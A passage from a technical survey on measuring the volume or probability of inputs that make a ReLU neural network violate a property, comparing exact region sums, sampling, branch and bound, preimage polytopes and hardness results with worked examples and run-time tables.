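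The number of inputs matters even when the boxes are few. *Adaptive Computation of the Klee's Measure in High Dimensions* cites a proof that a fast algorithm for the volume of a union of boxes in d dimensions could also quickly find d vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other (a clique of size d). Bringmann and Friedrich note that, under a standard conjecture about such problems, no algorithm for n boxes runs in n^{o(d)} time. Under that conjecture, the exponent must grow in proportion to d for any exact method that handles the box networks.

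### What overlap costs

For boxes in a few dimensions, some exact methods are much faster than the naive one of going through every intersection, of which m overlapping sets can have up to 2^m − 1. The number of intersections therefore doesn't show that overlap was the real obstacle. Mark Overmars and Chee-Keng Yap published a faster method in 1988 that takes about n^{d/2} log n steps for n boxes in d dimensions. For 1,000 boxes in three dimensions, n^{d/2} is about 32,000, while 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has more than 300 digits. Listing the regions of the box network may well be slower than their method. All the network's switching surfaces lie on hyperplanes where two of the 2dn face distances are equal or one of them is zero, but for fixed d this only limits the number of regions to about n^{2d}.

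If a random estimate is good enough, overlap costs even less. Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Neal Madras published a sampling method in 1989 for counting the solutions of formulas in disjunctive normal form, and Bringmann and Friedrich carry it over to geometric sets. For n sets, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the volume of each set, and add the volumes to get V, which counts overlaps several times.
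2. Pick a set with probability proportional to its volume, and draw a random point from it.
3. Pick sets uniformly at random until one of them contains the point, and count the picks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and multiply the average number of picks by V/n.

A point that lies in k of the sets is k times as likely to be chosen in step 2 as a point in only one. But step 3 then takes only n/k picks on average, so the two effects cancel. The expected number of picks is nU/V, where U is the volume of the union, so step 4 gives U.

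For the two squares, V is 8. The point lands in the overlap with probability 1/4, and one pick is then enough. Otherwise, it takes two picks on average. The average number of picks is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 1.75, and 8/2 × 1.75 = 7.

If volumes, random points and membership tests are all exact, Bringmann and Friedrich show that

8 ln(8) · (1 + ε) · n/ε²

picks in total are enough for a relative error of at most ε with probability at least 3/4. For the 90 slabs and an error of 1%, that is about 15 million picks, each of which compares a point with at most 20 faces. An ordinary computer does this in seconds, whereas the network has more than 10¹⁰ regions to list. The number of picks also doesn't depend on how small the union is compared with the input box, so the method works for rare violations if we already know the sets that contain them.

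For sets of general shape, this is close to the best possible. *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* (2024) proves that any method restricted to these three kinds of query needs on the order of n/ε² of them, even for polygons of equal area in the plane. For boxes in a fixed number of dimensions, the paper gives a faster method that takes about n + 1/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

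Disjoint pieces are still easier to measure than overlapping ones. By the previous section's calculation, measuring K disjoint pieces roughly and then refining the large ones takes K + 1/ε² units of work, while general overlapping sets need K/ε² queries. The gap widens when we can only estimate each volume. For n overlapping sets, Bringmann and Friedrich's guarantee requires each volume to be accurate to within ε²/(47n). With 1,000 sets and ε = 1%, that is about two parts in a billion, while disjoint pieces need only 1% accuracy each. Bringmann and Friedrich's bound for overlapping convex bodies grows like n³, though a sharper analysis might reduce it.

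For random estimates, then, the number of pieces matters whether or not they overlap, and overlap was never the main barrier. It is more useful to compare how many overlapping sets and how many disjoint sets are needed to describe the violating set. The slabs need 90 overlapping boxes, but more than 10¹⁰ regions. The reverse can happen for a single layer of neurons with positive output weights. With 50 neurons and five inputs, the description by maxima from the first section uses 2⁵⁰ − 1 (about 10¹⁵) overlapping sets, but the network has at most 2,369,936 regions. The procedures for listing regions work directly from a trained network's weights, whereas a short list of overlapping sets is not supplied with the network.

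### Measured run times with three inputs

Morettin and colleagues divide the work of their verification method in the same way. They say the number of polytopes to integrate over depends on the number of neurons, and the difficulty of each integral depends on the number of inputs. Their experiments use only three inputs, which keeps the integrals easy to compute, so the run times mostly reflect the search for polytopes.

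The network was a classifier with two classes and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and it classified every test input correctly. Around each of 100 test points, the program calculated the probability that a random input within a given distance would get a different label, and checked whether it exceeded 10%. The inputs followed a distribution learned from data, which is constant on each of a number of boxes. The computer had 28 cores. Bound propagation, which fixes stable neurons before the search begins, shortened the average run times considerably:

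| Distance | Without bound propagation | With bound propagation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.9 s | 0.35 s | 23 times |
| 0.05 | 83.9 s | 10.3 s | 8 times |
| 0.1 | 275.6 s | 71.4 s | 4 times |

The speed-up shrinks as the distance grows, presumably because more neurons switch inside a larger neighbourhood and bounds can fix fewer of them. Run times also varied widely between test points. At a distance of 0.1 with bound propagation, the standard deviation was 225 seconds, three times the average.

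Much of this variation depends on whether there are violations. The next table gives average times with bound propagation for three groups of test points, with each group's size in brackets.

| Distance | No label changes | Probability below 10% | Probability above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 s (87) | 154 s (5) | 624 s (8) |
| 0.15 | 50 s (80) | 749 s (12) | 2,105 s (8) |
| 0.2 | 100 s (72) | 1,618 s (16) | 5,067 s (12) |

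At a distance of 0.2, the 12 points in the last column took about 51 times as long on average as the points with no label changes, and accounted for about 65% of the total time. This suggests that K matters here as well as R, since the program integrates over polytopes only where labels change. But the tables give total times rather than numbers of polytopes, so we can't separate the two costs exactly.

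An average of 84 minutes is a long time for such a small network. Qi and colleagues counted about 12,660 regions per network in the box from −1 to 1 for untrained networks of the same shape. If the regions were spread evenly, a cube reaching 0.2 in each direction from its centre would intersect one or two hundred of them. The boxes of the input distribution cut these regions further, but the solver is also designed for logical formulas in general rather than for listing regions. The hardest cases may therefore reflect the solver's limits more than the cost of the sum itself.

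The program can also stop early because it only has to decide whether the probability exceeds 10%. Every term is non-negative, so once the partial sum passes 10%, the remaining terms can't change the answer. Morettin and colleagues split the search into up to 16 parts and started with those where quick sampling suggested the most evenly balanced splits. This reduced the average time for the hardest group from 5,067 to 2,744 seconds. When the probability stays below 10%, the program still has to go through every part.

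Comparing two models takes longer still. Morettin and colleagues also computed the probability that the network and a random forest of eight decision trees disagree near a test point. At a distance of only 0.1, the cases where this probability exceeded 10% took 4,981 seconds on average, or about 3,030 with the early stop.

Checking a property that compares two inputs to the same network also increases both R and d. For a model that predicts whether a person's income is above a limit, Morettin and colleagues checked whether a higher hourly wage ever lowers the prediction. The formula contains two copies of the network that share every input except the wage, which increases the number of inputs from three to four and the number of neurons from 16 to 32. Each region corresponds to a pair of activation patterns, so R can grow to the square of its original value. A version trained on unbiased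 data was 90% accurate but broke the rule in about 20% of the input volume.

### Exact sums with Gaussian inputs

ProbStar also computes an exact sum over regions, but for Gaussian inputs. It builds on star sets, which describe a polytope as the set of points c + Vα, where c is a centre, V is a matrix and α is any vector that satisfies given linear conditions. *NNV* (2020), a verification tool, applies the operations of a ReLU network to star sets with little computation, because multiplying by a weight matrix changes only c and V, and cutting along a neuron's switching surface adds one condition on α.

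*ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar as a star set whose variables α have a joint normal distribution. The probability of a ProbStar is the probability that α satisfies its conditions. Because the final pieces are disjoint, their probabilities can be summed.

Suppose a network has one standard normal input α and the output y = max(0, α − 1), and the property is that y never exceeds 1. The neuron splits the input range at α = 1 into two pieces with probabilities of 84.1% and 15.9%. Only the second piece can contain violations. They occur when α − 1 > 1, so α must be above 2, which has a probability of about 2.3%.

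*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a tool that uses star sets for both yes-or-no and quantitative verification. *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks* describes a related calculation for ACAS Xu that explores the network symbolically and measures the sets of inputs that satisfy the resulting conditions. Storing the pieces differently doesn't reduce the number of cuts, so the number of regions limits an exact ProbStar calculation as much as it limits any other sum.

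### Hardness of the whole task

The #P-completeness result by Marzari and colleagues applies to inputs on a grid, such as the numbers a computer can represent with a fixed number of decimal digits. The proof uses an existing construction that turns a logical formula into a network. They show that each assignment satisfying the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so the number of satisfying assignments equals the number of violating inputs.

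The theorem concerns counts on a grid and doesn't directly cover continuous inputs, because an isolated violating input adds one to the count but nothing to the volume. The box network handles the continuous case, since its violating volume equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^d.

Marzari and colleagues' exact method repeatedly halves the input box until an ordinary verifier finds that each part is either entirely safe or entirely violating. This always ends on a grid, but with continuous inputs it never ends if the violating set is a triangle, because no finite number of boxes fills a triangle exactly. Even on a grid, the method may need many boxes for a simple shape. For example, with five inputs that each take 100 values, the violating points might be those whose inputs add up to more than half the maximum total. These points lie in a single polytope, but splitting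 them into boxes takes about 60 million boxes, because no box of violating points can contain two different points that only just exceed the limit.

All these proofs let the number of inputs grow, but keeping it fixed doesn't make the problem easy if the network can be deep. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, show this for integrating a network's output over the unit cube. They first turn a formula with n variables into a network with n inputs and three hidden layers. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 0 everywhere. If some assignment does, the output is 1 at every input within η of that assignment in each coordinate, where η is a constant slightly below 1/2, so the integral is at least ηⁿ.

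To get by with a single input t, they generate the n coordinates by folding. With η = 0.4, the folding function S(t) rises from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 0.4, stays at 1 until t = 0.6, and falls back to 0 at t = 1. The pair (t, S(t)) then comes close to all four combinations of 0 and 1:

| t | First variable, t | Second variable, S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.16 | near 0 | near 0 |
| 0.24 to 0.4 | near 0 | near 1 |
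| 0.6 to 0.76 | near 1 | near 1 |
| 0.84 to 1 | near 1 | near 0 |

Each interval has length 0.4² = 0.16. Folding again adds a third variable and gives eight intervals of length 0.4³, and so on. The network has one input and about n layers, but its output still depends on whether any of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfies the formula.

If the property is that the output never exceeds 1/2, the violating volume is zero if the formula can't be satisfied and at least ηⁿ if it can. A method that estimates the volume accurately enough to distinguish these cases therefore solves the satisfiability problem.

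Feischl and colleagues use this gap to limit how fast an algorithm's error can shrink. They assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for formulas with long clauses, no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. Under this assumption, no deterministic algorithm that runs for T steps can guarantee an error that shrinks substantially faster than 1/√T for all such networks, even if it can read every weight. Plain random sampling already achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound is for integrals, but the argument also applies to the violating volume because it has the same gap.

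Networks with one hidden layer are an exception for integrals, and Feischl and colleagues give fast methods for integrating them. The output is a weighted sum over the neurons, so we can integrate each neuron separately. This doesn't help us compute a violating volume, because whether the sum exceeds a limit depends on all the neurons together.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove the result mentioned earlier, that listing every region is essentially optimal in the worst case. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the listing takes about n^{Ld} steps, up to a polynomial factor. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, even deciding whether the output is positive anywhere requires an exponent that grows in proportion to d when L is fixed, and in proportion to L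 when d is fixed. This decision problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow.

The exact answer can also be too long to write down. In *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset*, Myrisiotis (2026) constructs functions of one input that take only about n log n bits to describe, but for which the average squared error of a network is a fraction whose denominator has on the order of 2ⁿ bits. Fractions grow in both this average and sums of exact volumes because the terms have different denominators.

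### Which quantity dominates

For ordinary trained networks, how the time divides between finding regions and measuring volumes depends mainly on the number of inputs. The times in the table below are for one core and again assume 300 neurons and one millisecond per region. They also assume that each violating piece is as complicated as a cube, which the standard method cuts into d! simplices, and that each simplex takes one microsecond.

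| Inputs | Regions (forecast) | Time to find them all | Time to measure one piece | Measuring takes longer if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 million | 75 minutes | 0.006 ms | never |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 230 days | 0.12 ms | never |
| 7 | 4.1 × 10¹³ | 1,300 years | 5 ms | over 1 region in 5 has violations |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 45 million years | 3.6 s | over 1 region in 3,600 has violations |

With up to about five inputs, finding the R regions takes most of the time, because measuring a piece takes less time than finding a region, and the number of pieces, K, can't exceed R if each region contributes at most one piece. With around seven inputs or more, measuring can take longer, but for a network of this size and a large box, finding the regions is already infeasible.

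In a small box, the number of inputs can matter more than the number of regions because each volume takes so long to compute. If only ten neurons are unstable in the box, there are at most 1,024 regions, and finding them takes about a second. But with 28 inputs, measuring a single cube-like piece took 62 minutes on 32 threads in Bruns's test, or about 33 hours of core time. Random-walk estimates replace the d! with a polynomial in d, and the work then depends mostly on K and the accuracy required.

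K also dominates when bounds discard nearly all the parts of the box that contain no violations before the search divides them. The number of pieces visited then falls towards K, so both parts of the computation grow in proportion to K. In the slab network, if the property required a positive output, the violating inputs would be the holes. No convex violating piece can contain points from two holes, so K would be at least 10¹⁰ however good the bounds were.

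## Getting a volume without listing every region

To compute the volume exactly, we have to keep cutting the input box until the network is affine on every piece that the boundary of the violating set crosses. If an approximate volume is enough, we can skip most of those cuts and accept either a small probability of error or a gap between a lower and an upper bound.

### Sampling the box

The simplest estimate draws n random inputs from the box, runs the network on each and takes the share that violates the property. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this share is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For an error of 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, we need

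n = ln(2/0.001) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 38,000

draws. The number of regions doesn't enter the formula, and neither does the number of inputs. In the ACAS Xu architecture (five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons), one run of the network takes about 13,000 multiplications, so a computer finishes all the draws in well under a second.

An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful if the violation rate p is one in a million. All n draws miss the violations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it takes about 4.6 million draws to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one. Estimating the rate to within 10%, again with 99% confidence, takes about 660 million draws. For the ACAS Xu architecture, that is about 9 × 10¹² multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in minutes. Violations that are ten times rarer take ten times as much work, and larger networks need more multiplications per draw.

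If none of the 38,000 draws violates the property, we can put a tighter bound on the violation rate p than p ≤ 0.01. A rate above 0.00018 would have produced at least one violation with a probability of 99.9%. But no number of draws without a violation can prove that the rate is zero.

The guarantee is statistical, so an engineer who screens 1,000 networks at 99.9% confidence should allow for one wrong interval, without knowing which. Sampling also returns only scattered points, but shielding needs a description of the violating set.

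### Branch and bound on boxes

Branch and bound gives an interval that is certain to contain the violating volume. Boetius and colleagues only ever cut boxes into smaller boxes, whose volumes are trivial to compute:

1. Start with the input box as the only undecided box.
2. Take a batch of undecided boxes, the most probable ones first, and compute bounds on the output over each.
3. If the bounds prove that all inputs in a box violate the property, or that none does, count the whole box as violating or safe.
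4. Halve each remaining box in the batch along one input, and return to step 2.

At every stage, the violating volume is at least the total volume of the violating boxes, and at most the volume of the input box minus the total volume of the safe ones. We can stop once the two bounds are close enough.

The bounds are linear, like those used earlier for pruning. An unstable neuron with pre-activation z outputs at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

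The first example on the unit square shows how this works. The network's output is y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the property is that y never exceeds 1/2, and the true violating volume is 5/16. To keep the trace short, the first round halves the range of both inputs. The second round halves the range of x₁ in the boxes still undecided.

| Round | x₁ | x₂ | Bounds on y | Result | Area |
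|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | safe | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 | safe | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 5/4 | undecided | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 | 0 to 5/4 | undecided | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 | at least 1/2 | violating | 1/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 | at least 1/2 | violating | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 5/6 | undecided | 1/8 |
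| 2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/2 to 1 | 0 to 5/6 | undecided | 1/8 |

In the first violating box, the slope α = 1 gives y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1. This bound exceeds 1/2 everywhere in the box except on the edge x₁ = 3/4, which has no area. The second neuron switches inside the box, so the box covers parts of two activation regions, and the program counts the box without separating them.

The first round bounds the violating volume between 0 and 1/2, and the second between 1/4 and 1/2. Later rounds narrow the interval, but its endpoints never meet because the remaining violations form two triangles.

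Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true probability if the program keeps splitting every input and the output has zero probability of lying exactly on the limit. Their fastest rule splits the input that it estimates will improve the bounds most, but the proof doesn't cover this rule because it could stop splitting an input altogether. Halving the longest side every few splits restores the guarantee, and the program runs about as fast. The published program doesn't account for rounding, so its bounds are certain only in exact arithmetic.

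The boxes that stay undecided lie along the edge of the violating set. Suppose that edge has an area of about 1, and the bounds decide every box that doesn't touch it. About 1/s^(d−1) boxes of side s then stay undecided, with a total volume of about s. Reducing the gap to 0.01 therefore takes on the order of 100 boxes for two inputs, 10⁸ for five and 10¹⁴ for eight. The number of regions affects these counts only indirectly, through the shape of the edge and the quality of the bounds.

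Boetius and colleagues bounded the rate at which each of three ACAS Xu networks violates a standard safety property, using a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The exact rates come from an earlier tool, ProVe_SLR, which ran on stronger hardware.

| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Interval after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
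| Interval after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

Within an hour, every interval is less than 0.7 percentage points wide. For network 4,9, though, the upper bound is still more than three times the lower bound, so the method can leave a large relative error when failures are rare.

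It was also much faster than a method that divides the inputs into polytopes. In a test that varied two inputs of one ACAS Xu network, it took 21 seconds per problem on average, whereas Converse and colleagues had reported 33 minutes on better hardware. The two groups drew their reference inputs separately, so the problems were similar but not identical.

To find the method's limits, Boetius and colleagues trained networks to predict incomes from one to eight discrete inputs, and checked whether the predictions favoured one sex. For networks with ten hidden neurons, the program solved every problem with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight inputs. Ten neurons allow at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 activation regions, so the number of regions can't have been the obstacle. Summing the regions' volumes would not have solved these problems directly, though, because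 discrete inputs require a weighted count of the points in each polytope instead of a volume.

With four inputs, the running time hardly changed as the network grew from ten neurons to 10,000. A layer of 10,000 neurons can divide the input space into up to about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ regions. But these four inputs have only 38,000 possible combinations, which limits the number of boxes for any network. The larger networks also predicted no better than the small ones, so their decision boundaries may have been just as simple.

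Boxes also help when the inputs are not uniform. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. For correlated Gaussian inputs, the program can work with independent inputs and add a linear layer in front of the network to correlate them. The leading yes-or-no verifiers cut along neurons, but Boetius and colleagues don't, because this produces polytopes, which are much harder to integrate over.

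### Covering the set with polytopes

Unlike boxes, polytopes can follow slanted edges. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into it, so the violating set is the preimage of the forbidden outputs. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, approximate a preimage from the inside with disjoint polytopes.

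Suppose the output for an input x belongs to the set if every condition gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 holds. On each box, linear bounds give an affine function below each gᵢ. The inputs in the box where all these affine functions are at least zero form a polytope, since linear inequalities define it. Every gᵢ is also at least zero there, so the polytope lies inside the preimage. Polytopes from different boxes don't overlap, so the sum of their volumes is at most the volume of the preimage.

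In the example, two boxes were still undecided after the second round. In the one with x₁ from 1/2 to 3/4 and x₂ from 0 to 1/2, the slope α = 0 for the second neuron gives y ≥ x₁ − x₂, so all inputs in the box with x₁ − x₂ > 1/2 violate the property. They form a triangle of area 1/32, which is exactly the violating part of this box. The other undecided box contains the mirror image of this triangle. Adding the two triangles to the two violating boxes gives 1/4 + 2/32 = 5/16, the exact answer.

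The slope α = 1 would have given the bound y ≥ 2x₁ − 1, whose right-hand side never exceeds 1/2 in that box, so the polytope would have been empty. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to increase the polytope's volume, which they estimate from random points. A bad estimate can make the polytope smaller than necessary, but not invalid.

The program then splits the piece whose polytope appears to miss the most volume. It can do this in two ways:

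- Input splitting halves the range of one input. The program tries each input and chooses the one that promises the largest total volume.
- ReLU splitting cuts a piece where an unstable neuron switches, and prefers a neuron that divides the piece evenly. The neuron is then affine on each side, so its relaxation error disappears. If the switching surface bends inside the piece, the program uses linear bounds on the neuron's pre-activation to draw flat cuts. For a valid inner approximation, each side may contain only inputs for which these bounds settle the neuron's state.

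Once the program has split every unstable neuron, the linear bounds are exact and the polytopes are the pieces of the exact sum. ReLU splitting can therefore decide whether, say, 90% of inputs satisfy a property, given enough time, but in the worst case it has to list every region.

Zhang and colleagues tested input splitting on VCAS, a set of nine networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Each network has one hidden layer of 21 neurons. The task was to describe the inputs for which the first advisory scores highest. On average, an exact method needed 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds, while the approximation needed 12 polytopes and 11.3 seconds, making it 564 times as fast. The 12 polytopes covered 91.0% of the volume, as estimated from random points, against a target of 90%.

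Much of the factor of 564 comes from the slowness of the exact method. The test fixed one of VCAS's four inputs, and a layer of 21 neurons with three free inputs has at most 1,562 regions. Since Hyperlyve lists several hundred regions in under 5 seconds, an exact sum for VCAS should now take about as long as the approximation did.

In *PREMAP*, Zhang and colleagues added an outer approximation, which uses linear upper bounds instead of lower ones. On VCAS, the inner approximation averaged 15 polytopes and again covered about 91% of the true volume. A single outer polytope, which took about a second to compute, had 104% of the true volume. Together, the two approximations give lower and upper bounds on the volume.

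When violations are rare, approximating the violating set bounds their rate more tightly than approximating the safe set. If 99.9% of inputs are safe, covering 91% of the safe set shows only that the violation rate is below about 9%. Covering 91% of the violating set shows that the rate is at least 0.091%, close to the true 0.1%, and an outer approximation of the violating set gives a similarly close upper bound.

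The approximation saves more on larger networks. For a controller with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, 677 polytopes, computed in under ten minutes, covered 75% of a preimage. Hyperlyve found more than six million regions in a network of this size, though possibly in a different input box. The number of polytopes needed for this controller rises steeply as the target coverage approaches 100%.

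Input splitting works better than ReLU splitting for networks with few inputs because one cut can stabilise several neurons. In a smaller box for the same controller, input splitting covered 94.5% with two polytopes, while ReLU splitting needed 226 to cover 75%. For images, halving the range of one of 784 pixels has very little effect, so Zhang and colleagues split neurons instead.

On an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, the 2023 version covered 16.5% of the correctly classified inputs when every pixel could change by up to 0.09. The 2025 version covered 75.1% with 563 polytopes in about six minutes. In this version, each split tightens the bounds of the whole network through an extra multiplier for every split neuron. Large changes to a small area remained difficult, and 678 polytopes covered about 43% when a patch of 4 × 4 pixels in the centre could take any values.

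Every polytope in these image tests provably contains only correctly classified images, but the coverage is estimated by sampling because computing exact volumes in 784 dimensions is infeasible. The difference between exact and estimated volume also matters when certifying that a property holds for a given percentage of inputs. The 2023 algorithm computes the exact volume before confirming the percentage. The version in the 2025 paper checks only an estimate, although its proof of correctness requires the exact volume.

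### Lower bounds from random halving

CountingProVe, the approximate method of Marzari and colleagues, combines sampling with an exact counter that works only on small boxes. One run goes as follows:

1. Try the exact counter on the current box, with a time limit of a fraction of a second.
2. If it doesn't finish, sample some violating inputs in the box and find their median along one input.
3. Cut the box at the median, keep one side at random and discard the other. Return to step 1.
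4. When the counter finishes after s cuts, multiply the violating volume it found by 2^s, and then by 2^(−β) as a safety margin.

The program repeats this t times and reports the smallest result.

Each violating input survives all s cuts with probability 2^(−s), so multiplying the surviving volume by 2^s gives the true volume on average. By Markov's inequality, the result with the safety margin applied exceeds the true volume with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest of t results is too large only if all of them are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives a confidence of about 99.2%.

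This holds for any choice of cuts, but bad cuts make the bound weak. Suppose the program cuts the unit square of the example once, at x₁ = 3/4. The right side contains a violating area of 1/4 and the left side 1/16, so a run returns about 1/2 or 1/8. The average is the correct 5/16, but the smallest result from many runs will be about 1/8. A cut at x₂ = 1/2 leaves a violating area of 5/32 on each side, so every run returns about 5/16.

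For an upper bound, the program runs on the safe inputs instead and subtracts the result from the total volume. Each bound holds with 99.2% confidence, so both hold with at least 98.4% confidence.

| Network | Inputs | Exact rate (time) | Interval (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| two layers of 32 | 2 | 20.78% (234 min) | 19.7–22.6% (42 min) |
| two layers of 32 | 5 | none within 24 h | 48.59–52.22% (124 min) |
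| two layers of 32 | 10 | none within 24 h | 74.25–77.23% (300 min) |
| ACAS Xu 2,7 | 5 | none within 24 h | 2.35–5.22% (240 min) |

Plain sampling does better on all of these. With 38,000 draws, it takes about a second to give an interval two percentage points wide at 99.9% confidence, with the same kind of statistical guarantee. An exact sum over regions would also suit the two-input network. With 64 neurons, the network is predicted to have about 2,081 regions, each a polygon whose area is easy to compute, so the 234 minutes reflect how long halving boxes takes.

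CountingProVe might be more useful for rare violations if step 2 used a counterexample search to find violating inputs. The published version samples inputs uniformly, so it can miss rare violations just as plain sampling does. When it finds no violating inputs, it cuts at random, and the lower bound can easily be zero.

Random sampling can also tighten the linear bounds themselves. Proven ranges for hidden neurons are often too wide. In a small example from *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025), the output lies between −33 and about 18.9, but interval bounds give −56 to 32 and linear bounds give −42 to 24.3. The paper replaces each neuron's proven range with the smallest and largest values seen in a random sample.

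A sampled range can miss extreme values, so the resulting bounds may fail for a small share of inputs. With at least ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R) draws, each end of the range, taken separately, is correct for at least a share R of inputs with confidence ψ. For R = 1 − 10⁻⁶ and ψ = 99%, this gives the same 4.6 million draws as before. The confidence is lower for both ends together. For R = 99%, 459 draws give 99% confidence for one end but only about 94% for both.

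Marzari and colleagues use these bounds to verify robustness, which is a yes-or-no question, and certify perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as the standard methods do. In a volume calculation, tighter bounds would decide boxes sooner, but up to a share 1 − R of each decided box could be wrong. Since the boxes are disjoint, the total error would be at most 1 − R of the input box. An error of that size is harmless if the violation rate is 20%. But keeping it below a rate of one in a million would take more than 4.6 million draws per neuron, and that many direct samples would probably find violations.

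### Choosing a method

Testing 38,000 random inputs is a sensible first step in every case, because it takes almost no compute and shows roughly how common violations are. If the answer must be certain, the next step is to count the unstable neurons in the box, which takes one pass of interval bounds. Substituting that count for N in the forecast N^d/d! roughly predicts the number of regions to list. The limits in the table are approximate and come from the tests and estimates above.

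| Inputs | Unstable neurons | Violation rate | Guarantee needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | any | above about 10⁻⁶ | statistical | sampling |
| up to 5 | up to about 100 | any | certain and exact | region sum |
| up to about 7 | too many for a region sum | above about 1% | certain, to within a point or so | branch and bound on boxes |
| up to about 8 | hundreds | any | certain lower bound and a description of the set | preimage polytopes |
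| 10 or more | up to about 20 | any | statistical | region list with random-walk volumes |
| 10 or more | more than about 20 | very low | certain | yes-or-no verifier |

The last row is a fallback. If the verifier proves that no input violates the property, the rate is zero and there is no volume to compute. If it finds a counterexample, none of these methods reliably gives a bound that is both certain and useful.

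With 100 unstable neurons and five inputs, the forecast is about 79 million regions. Hyperlyve would take about four and a half hours to list them at the speed it reached on ACAS Xu. The actual number of regions in a box is often far smaller, as it was in the ACAS Xu test, where Hyperlyve listed every region in 8 seconds. Computing the volumes of those regions should take about 5 more seconds.

The exact sum is still the right choice in such cases, particularly if violations are rare. A violating piece with a volume of 10⁻⁹ takes no longer to measure than a large one. Sampling would need billions of draws to find it, and branch and bound would have to shrink the gap between its bounds below 10⁻⁹. An exact sum can also rank two networks whose violation rates differ by less than the width of the available intervals.
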